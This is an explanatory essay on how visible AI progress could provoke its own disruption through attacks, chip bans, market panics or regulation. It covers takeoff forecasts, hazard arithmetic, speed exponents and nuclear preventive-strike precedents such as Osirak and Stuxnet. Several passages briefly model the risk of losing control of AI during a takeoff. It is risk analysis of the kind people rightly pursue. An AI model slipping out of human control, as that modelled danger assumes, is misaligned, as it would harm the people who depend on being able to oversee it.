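# Shocks that AI progress itself makes more likely: strikes, sanctions, panics and backlash during an AI takeoff

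## The claim that AI progress raises the risk of its own disruption

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to being at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, marks the start with the Automated Coder, a system so capable that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and the end with top-expert-dominating AI. The length of this period is very uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that the group's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

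Rival governments, investors, workers and voters would all have reasons to respond to an AI takeoff, however long it lasted. Some of their responses would be shocks, meaning sudden events that change the pace of AI development, such as an attack on a data centre, a ban on chip exports, a market crash or a government order to withdraw a model. The claim is that visible AI progress makes such shocks more likely.

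Economists distinguish exogenous shocks, which come from outside a system, from endogenous shocks, which the system generates. A large solar flare that knocks out power grids is an exogenous shock to AI development, because AI progress does not affect how often the sun flares. If a state bombs a rival's data centre because it expects the rival's AI to leave it defenceless within a year, the shock is endogenous, because AI progress created the motive and so made the attack more likely. Many events fall in between. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could break out for reasons much older than AI and still be somewhat more likely because of it.

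### How forecasters model a takeoff

Most quantitative forecasts treat a takeoff as a production process. Its inputs include compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and the work of researchers looking for better methods. Forecasters often combine the two into a single quantity, effective compute, in which a software improvement that halves the compute needed for training counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Steady growth becomes a takeoff when AI systems do part of the research, because better AI then speeds up research, which in turn improves AI.

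*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes a takeoff in three stages. First, AI takes over coding, which lets a lab run its experiments faster. Next, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, AI improves itself and human researchers are obsolete. Whether progress in this last stage speeds up or slows down depends largely on how fast research taste improves compared with how fast new ideas get harder to find. With better taste alone, at the group's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, though, successive doublings get shorter. Growing compute and further automation of coding also increase research speed.

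*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a wider feedback loop. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. This automates more labour tasks, the economy grows, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill for the research group Forethought, distinguishes three such loops. In the classic one, AI designs better AI software.

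### What the forecasts leave out

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the clearest list of exclusions. It forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, assuming no large-scale catastrophe (its examples are a solar flare, a pandemic and nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or the labs themselves, and no significant supply chain disruption. The list doesn't separate shocks unrelated to AI, such as solar flares, from those related to it, such as government slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic also made an "all-things-considered" forecast that allowed for factors such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. Lifland's median moved from 2027 or 2028, depending on the model, to 2030, and Jurkovic's moved from 2027 to 2028. Those shifts cover every factor outside the models, so they don't show how much wars and crashes contributed.

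By August 2026 the group had stopped allowing for slowdowns in its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they had not been very clear on the point. Their supplementary materials implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had assumed there was none. From then on their dates would be conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various levels of slowdown are. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition is narrower because, read literally, it rules out slowdowns from regulation or voluntary pauses but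 not from a war or a crash.

Users of *GATE* can imitate regulation by capping large training runs or taxing hardware purchases, and see how much this delays automation. The closest feature to a market scare is an optional add-on for uncertainty, in which investment changes when AI does better or worse than expected. But a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, and the model has no prices or interest rates, so it cannot simulate a market crash. Epoch AI considers the absence of strategic behaviour among AI firms a significant limitation, and hopes to add rules that restrict automation in occupations such as law. Its list of the model's limitations does not mention war or financial crises.

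Davidson and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate over time and how far it could go before reaching effective physical limits. They don't ask how an alarmed rival or a nervous investor would react in the meantime, and they treat the distribution of power as something an explosion would affect. Gan does include a danger that arises during the takeoff, but that danger is loss of control over AI. Compute in Gan's model doubles every six months regardless of events, so no embargo or air strike can slow it.

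There is a reasonable case for treating disruption as an assumption. Technical progress is hard enough to forecast without also predicting what governments and militaries will do, and a conditional forecast states its condition clearly. The drawback is that users must set disruption by hand. In *GATE*, a cap on training runs is no more likely when AI advances quickly than when it advances slowly, whereas the claim about endogenous shocks is that faster progress makes such a cap more likely.

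### The chain that the claim needs

For AI progress to cause its own disruption, five things have to happen in order:

1. AI capability rises.
2. Someone sees it rise.
3. They believe that it threatens or enriches them.
4. They act on the belief.
5. The act changes the pace of AI.

If any step in the causal chain fails, either no shock occurs or the shock has some other cause. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives an example from nuclear weapons. Russia has no bomb and hears that America will have one next year. If a state with the bomb wins every conflict, Russia can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. Russia would make that attempt only if it heard the news and believed that the bomb was decisive. Even then it might surrender, and a failed attempt would leave the American programme on schedule.

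There is already some evidence on how well the early links hold for AI. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded the scenario against events up to August 2026. Capability had followed it fairly closely, at roughly 70 to 90% of the predicted speed, but reactions had lagged. The group's biggest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen as their measure showed no movement, although they suspected that it was a poor measure and that AI had become more salient. The scenario also included an episode called "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and heavily prioritises compute, and as far as they could tell this had not happened. This is one scenario graded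 by the people who wrote it, but it is evidence against assuming that reactions follow capability automatically.

Part of the reason may be that outsiders see less than insiders do. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that companies' internal models run about 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% range from about a week to six months. That gap is small today but would be large in a takeoff that lasts a year. Close observers get surprised too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. From this Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI itself, which their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance less than three months earlier. They responded by shortening their timelines sharply and calling for an industry-wide pause, followed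 by an international agreement. They are now using a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown to argue for one. AI progress has changed their beliefs, but their call for a pause will become a shock only if somebody with the power to stop development agrees.

Beliefs about AI can also speed it up. Investors who expect AI to make them rich buy shares and finance data centres, and a crash comes when many of them change their minds at once. A disappointment, rather than an advance, may trigger the crash, so the claim has to cover expectations about progress as well as progress itself.

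The last link in the claim, from an act to a change in the pace of AI progress, may not hold. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model it therefore does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Even if a lab in the model halves the share of its compute that goes to research, from 50% to 25%, the takeoff lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, because the lab reaches each later stage with more chips than it otherwise would have had. That result assumes compute grows without interruption, so a shock that destroyed chips or cut off their supply could delay the takeoff much more.

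### Monthly hazard and total risk

The risk of a shock can be measured by its hazard, the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards over a period. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. The probability is a little below the sum because each month's hazard applies only if no shock has happened earlier. The gap widens with larger hazards. At 10% a month for 18 months, the sum is 1.8 and the probability is about 83%. In general, a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

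This makes it possible to ask separately whether faster AI progress raises the monthly hazard and whether it raises the total risk over the whole takeoff, two questions that people often conflate. A fast takeoff may be more provocative in any given month but end sooner. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Length of takeoff | Hazard per month | Cumulative hazard | Probability of a shock |
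|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 12 months | 1% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 12 months | 3% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 12 months | 6% | 0.72 | 51% |

A takeoff three times as fast carries more total risk only if the monthly hazard more than triples. If the hazard rises by less than that, the faster takeoff is safer in this respect, even though each month is more dangerous. Gan finds a similar tradeoff in the risk of losing control of AI. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed at that level, so delay reduces the danger only if the first effect is larger. Delay may likewise provoke rivals less in any one month, but it gives them more months to act.

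A forecast that assumes no disruption leaves out how the risk of disruption depends on takeoff speed. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a 12-month and a 36-month takeoff, provided nobody interferes. If shocks are exogenous and strike at 1% a month at either speed, the fast takeoff avoids them 89% of the time and the slow one 70%, so an undisturbed takeoff is more likely to be fast. If the fast takeoff instead provokes a hazard of 6% a month while the slow one still faces 1%, the fast one avoids shocks only 49% of the time, and an undisturbed takeoff is more likely to be slow. A reader can correct for exogenous shocks afterwards by applying the same monthly hazard to every speed. Endogenous shocks require a separate correction for each speed, which the forecasts do not supply.

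No one can observe these hazards directly, so the evidence is a handful of past events, some from AI and some from older technologies. An event supports the claim only if the same six questions can be answered about it. What was the trigger, and was it a visible advance? Who acted? How long did they take? How large was the disruption? How did it affect the pace of AI, or of whatever technology they were trying to stop? What else could explain it? The last question is usually the hardest, because answering it requires estimating how likely the event would have been if the technology had not advanced.

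## How the hazard can depend on the stage and speed of takeoff

A takeoff can grow more dangerous as it reaches later stages, because more capable AI gives rivals and investors more to react to. It can also grow more dangerous as it speeds up, because people have less time to adjust to each advance. Whether a faster takeoff carries more or less total risk depends on how much of the danger comes from its stage and how much from its speed.

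### An 18-month takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a simple model that keeps stage and speed apart. A capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end, and rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is a lab's installed compute, and x is the share it spends on capability research. The exponent ε sets how much extra research compute helps. It is 1/2, so a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F, which rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better AI does better research.

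Compute doubles every six months in the model, and labs put half of it into capability research. With these settings, F reaches 1 after 18 months. Gan took that length from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it. F takes about 15 months to pass 1/2 and only about three more to reach 1. By the end, the lab has eight times as much compute as at the start, which makes its research about 2.8 times as fast. That research is also ten times as productive, so capability is rising about 28 times as fast as in the first month.

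The tenfold rise in productivity is an assumption, and a smaller rise would make the last stretch longer. The scale of the index is also a convention, so F = 1/2 does not mean that AI is half as capable on any benchmark.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan writes the monthly hazard of losing control of AI as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger of having AI of capability F in use, which accumulates every month. The term k(F) × dF/dt is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which accumulates with every unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard of every later model by about 0.36.

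The distinction between state and step risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although some mentions are older, according to an entry on the EA Forum. Asteroid strikes are a state risk, because the longer humanity goes without a defence, the more likely a strike becomes. The creation of the first superintelligent AI is a step risk, because the danger comes all at once.

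Delay affects step risks and state risks differently. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) illustrates this with rough numbers. Another year of AI safety work might cut the step risk by about one percentage point, while another year of exposure to natural disasters adds about 0.0001 percentage points. On those figures delay is clearly worthwhile, but natural disasters are among the smallest state risks, and a hostile government with missiles could pose a much larger one.

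A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), applies the distinction to a slowdown. People live with each level of AI for longer, so the total state hazard rises, while the total step hazard is the same at any pace. During a pause the step hazard falls to zero, but the existing AI is still in use and dangerous.

Gan sets the total danger at 75% over a full-speed takeoff, following a worked example from the AI Futures Project, and also reports results for 25%. Gan assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so the monthly hazard averages about 2% for the first 15 months and about 35% for the last three. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

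### From loss of control to outside shocks

Shocks from outside the labs differ from the danger that Gan models, but their hazard can have the same two parts. If a government fears a rival's AI, each month that AI exists gives the government another chance to attack, which is a state hazard. A market panic may be more likely to follow a release. If each release carries its own chance of a panic, regardless of the time between releases, that is a step hazard. The form of Gan's equation carries over to these shocks, but there is no reason for the numbers to be the same.

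The safety term does not carry over directly either. Governments may get better at managing AI crises over time, but a hostile government can also use the time to prepare an attack. What the equation does need is a term for visibility, the share of real AI progress that rivals, investors and the public can see. The simplest way to add it is as a multiplier, v, between 0 and 1:

λ = v × [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt]

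If outsiders see half of the progress, the hazard is half as large. Visibility can also rise suddenly. If a leak reveals in one week what a lab did over six months, progress will look much faster to outsiders than it was.

Reactions also take time. In the last month of Gan's 18-month takeoff, a legislature that needs six months to act would be responding to the capability of month 12, when F was only about 0.29. If every stage took twice as long, it would be responding to F = 0.5. A fast takeoff is therefore somewhat less exposed to reactions from slow institutions, but hardly less exposed to reactions from investors, who can sell within minutes.

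### The speed exponent

In Gan's equation, the hazard can be independent of speed (state hazard) or proportional to it (step hazard). Neither kind makes a faster takeoff riskier in total. Speed adds risk in the model only because labs reach each capability level with less safety knowledge. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, slowing down only adds risk, and labs would not slow down even under a common rule.

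The idea that rapid progress provokes its own disruption may therefore need a steeper relationship. Suppose the monthly hazard is c × s^n, where s is the speed of progress, c is a constant and n is the speed exponent. A capability gain of size G takes G/s months, so the cumulative hazard over that gain is

H = c × s^n × G/s = c × G × s^(n−1)

If n is 0, H equals c × G/s, the monthly hazard times the duration, so a slower takeoff carries more risk. If n is 1, speed doesn't affect the total, because the monthly hazard rises in the same proportion as the number of months falls. If n is 2, H equals c × G × s, so doubling the speed doubles the total even though the takeoff lasts half as long. In general, faster progress raises the total only if n is greater than 1. For example, a 12-month takeoff with a hazard of 6% a month and a 36-month one with 1% a month imply that n is about 1.6.

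*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives the same threshold for technology in general. In its model, the hazard varies with the speed of technological change raised to a power. If policy does not respond, acceleration lowers the total risk when that power is below 1 and raises it when the power is above 1. The paper identifies a power of exactly 1 with the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. The total risk then depends on the number of pulls, not the time between them, so the only question is when to stop.

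An exponent as high as 2 could arise from overlap between advances. Suppose governments need three months to adjust to each major advance, and a crisis breaks out only if another advance arrives before they have finished. Doubling the pace then doubles the number of advances each month and roughly doubles the chance that each one overlaps with the next, so the monthly hazard roughly quadruples. The relationship weakens once overlaps become common, because the chance of an overlap cannot go above 100%.

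In this example, the timing comes from Gan, but the hazards are illustrative assumptions of 1% a month for the first 15 months of a full-speed takeoff and 4% a month for the last three. The cumulative hazard is 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27, which is a 24% chance of a shock. At half speed, the two periods last 30 months and six months. If the exponent n is 0, the monthly hazards stay the same and the total doubles to 0.54. If n is 1, they halve and the total is still 0.27. If n is 2, they fall to a quarter and the total is 0.135.

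| Speed exponent | Half speed (36 months) | Full speed (18 months) | Double speed (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 24% | 42% |

By Gan's formula, a lab that wanted to halve the speed of its takeoff, so that it took 36 months instead of 18, would have to cut the share of compute it spends on capability research from 50% to about 3.4%.

A single uninterrupted takeoff would not be enough to determine the exponent. In the example, the hazard quadruples between the first 15 months and the last three, while the average speed rises fivefold. The increase in speed could explain the higher hazard, but so could the increase in capability. A pause could separate the two explanations, because a hazard that depends on speed would vanish when progress stopped, while one that depends on capability would continue. In the second case, the timing of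 the pause would matter a great deal. A six-month pause begun in the last three months, when the hazard is 4% a month, would raise the chance of a shock from 24% to 40%, while the same pause in the first year would raise it only to 28%.

A hazard can also combine different exponents. Suppose that at full speed half of the hazard in the example is state hazard and the other half has an exponent of 2. The chance of a shock is then 24% at full speed and 29% at either half or double speed, because a slower takeoff leaves more time for a shock and a faster one is more likely to provoke one. Full speed is the safest in this case because the two parts contribute equally to the total there.

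Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion with a revised version of the growth model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they note that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if the hazard is strictly convex in their rate, meaning that it rises more and more steeply as experiments speed up. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero whenever there is any state risk. They expect it to be positive in most cases and possibly high.

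### Kreps and Brundage on the danger of speed

Two chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, in effect give conflicting views of the exponent, although neither author describes them that way. Both chapters are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work.

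Kreps, a political scientist, sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or intend. States then assume the worst and build up their own capabilities, their rivals respond, and striking early can start to look better than waiting to face a stronger enemy. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the ambiguous period, and AGI itself might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade. Her account is close to a state hazard, with an exponent near 0 and a hazard that falls at the end.

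Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the pace of AI progress is itself destabilising. A state might attack because it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, and it might have only weeks or months to decide. Automated weapons could also escalate a clash before any human understood it. Brundage also thinks competition already leaves less time for care. Companies often give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months.

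This supports an exponent above 0 but doesn't establish one above 1. Brundage's best evidence for a steeper relationship is the Cold War. He argues the Cold War became fairly stable only after a long period in which both sides developed ideas such as mutually assured destruction and invested in diplomacy and contact between their militaries.

The two authors therefore draw different lessons from the same history. If ambiguity ends when the technology reaches a certain level, getting there sooner shortens the dangerous period. If it ends only after governments have spent years building hotlines and inspection regimes, rapid progress means the most powerful systems arrive before those exist. Diplomatic experience would then have the same role as safety knowledge in Gan's equation, and a slower takeoff could be safer even with an exponent of 0. The second reading seems to fit the nuclear case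 better, since the weapons existed throughout the period of crises that Kreps describes.

They also disagreed about dates, with Kreps putting full AGI 15 to 30 years away and Brundage expecting AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are much closer to Brundage's, which weakens the argument for hurrying. At a hazard of 1% a month, halving a 20-year ambiguous period removes 1.2 from the cumulative hazard, while halving an 18-month takeoff removes only 0.09.

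Transparency is also disputed. Kreps assumes that governments can observe some indicators of progress, such as published evaluations and the scale of training runs, and she concedes that a state that discloses more than its rivals may put itself at a disadvantage. The volume's editors think the outcome will probably depend partly on whether competitive pressure makes such transparency less likely. If it does, a faster race would be more secretive, and the benefit she expects from speed would shrink.

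Her argument also shows a problem with treating visibility as a simple multiplier. A multiplier works for shocks that come from alarm at what people can see, such as a crash or a chip ban. It is wrong for a war that starts because one government misjudges what another is hiding, since that risk rises as visibility falls.

### Hazards that rise and then fall

State hazard need not keep rising with capability. A rival may be most tempted to attack midway through a takeoff, when the leader's advantage is plain but a strike could still work. Later the leader may be too strong for an attack to succeed. The hazard would then rise and fall, and if the exponent is 0, the most dangerous course is to linger near the peak.

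In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of existential risk from technology, the hazard also rises and then falls as technology advances, but for a different reason. As a society grows richer, it values extra consumption less and survival more, so it gives up more output for safety. Pollution often follows a similar path as income grows. In their illustration, with a hazard of 0.1% a year and economic growth of 2% a year, a sudden leap forward of ten years raises the chance of long-term survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

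Policy responses also change the threshold for the speed exponent. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any exponent below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to safety policy and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2 or below, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call standard, the threshold is above 2, so a brief acceleration would lower total risk even with an exponent of 2.

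That result is a poor guide to an AI takeoff. It assumes a single planner who sets the best possible policy and has no rivals, and an 18-month takeoff leaves little time for growing wealth to change anyone's priorities. Stricter policy also lowers the hazard in the paper's model, whereas some of the shocks considered here, such as a government order to withdraw an AI model, are themselves stricter policies.

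*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth that follows an AI takeover. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. This conclusion can reverse if the benefits of growth have no upper limit.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is more favourable to speed. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

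Outside shocks would change how risky that pause is. It comes at a high level of capability, where the state hazard in the worked example above is four times its first-year level. Each month of the pause gives rivals another opportunity to attack if they still have some hope of success, but the pause adds little risk from outside if the hazard has already passed its peak.

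## Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes as a precedent

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The best-documented attacks of this kind on a technology project are those on nuclear programmes. Many other nuclear programmes were never attacked, and comparing the two groups gives some evidence about what makes an attack more likely.

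### Why a rising state cannot buy off its rival

War destroys wealth, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason rational governments still fight is the commitment problem, in which a good bargain exists but one side would later have reason to break it, and nobody could stop it. He compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a promise of peace, even if they understand each other's motives perfectly.

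Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a shift in power can create the same difficulty. A state that is weak but will soon be strong must compensate its rival for not attacking today, but will want to take the compensation back once it is strong. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still can.

Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 a year. Both value each year's benefit 10% less than the previous year's, so the future stream is worth 10 today. A war would destroy a fifth of that and leave the winner with 8. The stronger state has a 75% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 6 to it. Next year, a new weapon will give the other state the 75% chance, so fighting will be worth 6 to that state and it will accept no less. The most it can credibly offer its rival is the whole benefit this year, worth 1, and 4 of the 10 from next year on, worth 3.6 today.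 That totals 4.6, less than the 6 the stronger state expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

Powell's general condition for war is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ is what its rival could secure, B is the value of the whole stream and δ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. The left side measures how much the shift in power changes what the two states could secure by fighting, and the right side is what peace would save. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 and the right side is 2.

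The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same shift took four years in equal steps, the rising state could hand over the entire benefit of 10 for four years and 4 afterwards, an offer worth about 6.06 today and just enough to prevent the war. If it took three years, the best offer would be worth about 5.63, which is too little. Since only the speed differs, this acts like a speed exponent above 1 near the threshold.

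### Hidden programmes and imminent ones

Powell takes the shift in power as given. *What Caused the Iraq War* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) summarises a theory in which the shift results from a state's decision to build weapons. If rivals could see every such decision, there would be no preventive wars, because the threat of attack would deter the building. War happens because a state cannot credibly promise not to build in secret. It becomes more likely as rivals' information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the cost of fighting.

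They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders lost confidence that they would detect a threat in time, and weapons inspections in Iraq gave ambiguous results. Iraq turned out to have no nuclear programme. North Korea did have one, but war there would have been far more damaging because it could have inflicted heavy conventional losses on the United States and its allies. David Lake, who debated them, attributed the Iraq war to cognitive bias and self-delusion on both sides. He argued that commitment and information problems exist everywhere, so they cannot explain why Iraq was the target.

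In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. The programme moves from an early stage to an advanced one, and the watching state occasionally learns which stage it has reached. The longer the state goes without news, the more it suspects that the programme is advanced. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of reaching the advanced stage, and from there a 30% chance each year of producing a bomb. By their formula, the watching state should put the chance that the programme is advanced at about 15% after one year without news and about 41% after five. After long enough without news, it may attack a programme that is still at the early stage.

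Faster progress can make war less or more likely, depending on how much faster it is. Bas and Coe show in an appendix that, in the model, making a programme slightly easier to complete does not change how long the watcher waits. More programmes then finish before an attack, and war becomes less likely. If the programme becomes much easier, the watcher generally attacks so much sooner that war becomes more likely. Small changes do not affect the wait because the watcher reviews its policy only at intervals. Bas and Coe defend this as realistic, since governments turn to other business between reviews.

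In Bas and Coe's model, better monitoring generally makes war more likely because the monitoring state is more likely to detect a programme at an advanced stage, although mistaken wars become rarer. Debs and Monteiro reach the opposite conclusion because in their model no state starts a programme that its rival is sure to see and attack. AI currently looks closer to Bas and Coe's model, because American and Chinese companies develop it openly and the possibility of attack has not stopped them.

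### The record of attacks

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions from 1941 to the early 2010s when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that had other causes. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites during the 1991 Gulf War. Only two were surprise raids outside a war, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

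Governments also considered attacks that they did not carry out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, and Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967.

Even the list of completed attacks includes some that nuclear progress did not provoke. Bas and Coe treat the Gulf War as an outside interruption of Iraq's programme. They also exclude American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which punished it for defying the Gulf War settlement and hit inactive facilities that inspectors had sealed.

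In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically analysed every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. States were considerably more likely to attack or consider attacking countries with which they had a history of violent conflict (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). The open-science group FORRT lists a reproduction that got the same coefficient from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases. Authoritarian governments were also more likely to be targeted. According to Fuhrmann, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though several democracies built or considered building the bomb.

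In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Yet Fuhrmann's cases include several in which such fears helped to stop an attack, among them India's plan and President George W. Bush's refusal to order a US strike on the Syrian reactor. Both may be right, since perceived threat could determine which programmes a government thinks about attacking, while fear of retaliation or condemnation influences whether it goes ahead.

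Bas and Coe's evidence suggests a larger role for progress. They count a programme as nearing success if the low end of the intelligence estimate of the time to a bomb is four years or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports their results for peacetime. The chance of an attack was about 6% when the bomb seemed less than four years away and 1.9% when it seemed further off. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first case.

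Each observation appears to be one year of a programme, since the appendix gives every programme a first and last year. If so, a programme that spent four years near success would face about a 22% chance of attack, and one that spent 18 months there would face about 9%. These rates are based on very few attacks, and they are better evidence of how the risk of attack varies with a programme's stage than of how it varies with speed.

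### Osirak, 1981

Israel's most famous raid is an exception to the pattern of waiting until the last moment. Iraq was building Osirak, a research reactor supplied by France for peaceful use and under international safeguards. Israel had watched the programme closely since about 1974, and in 1977 it approached Iran about a joint strike. Iranian aircraft damaged the reactor slightly in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. Israel destroyed it in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

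Bas and Coe judge that nobody believed Iraq was near a bomb, because it had not finished a suitable reactor, and they reach the same judgment about Syria in 2007. Both countries depended on a single main facility, so a small raid could set them back a long way. Waiting might have given them time to build others. Iraq had also fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin described an Iraqi bomb as the prelude to another Holocaust. This history of war may explain more of Israel's decision to strike Iraq than the reactor's progress does.

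The raid forced Iraq to start again but did not end its effort. Bas and Coe assume, in line with what they call the conventional wisdom, that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without the Gulf War. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Scholars still dispute whether destroying Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one in secret. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a warning that attacks can force a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

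### China, 1963 to 1964

President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried by China's nuclear programme, and American officials feared that China would soon become the fifth nuclear power. Fuhrmann describes options for stopping it that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

One explanation for the US decision not to strike China's nuclear programme is that officials thought a strike could require too much military effort. Another is the change of president, as Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy in November 1963. A review in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of history and security, of a theory that emphasises leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons links the decision to drop the military options on the eve of China's test to optimism. If that is correct, the risk of a preventive attack can change sharply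 with no change in the technology. China was still at risk after it had the bomb, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking its nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to 2026

Iran is the hardest kind of target in this record. According to Fuhrmann, an attacker would probably need to destroy enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom, a heavy water plant, a uranium conversion centre and two reactors.

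Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz by changing their speed. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Bas and Coe report that from 2003 to early 2005 the two governments appear to have believed Iran was within four years of a bomb, and that American estimates then moved the date to 2010 at the earliest. The worm probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced. Estimates of how long it delayed the programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran had already begun building its Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom, so Stuxnet did not cause the move underground.

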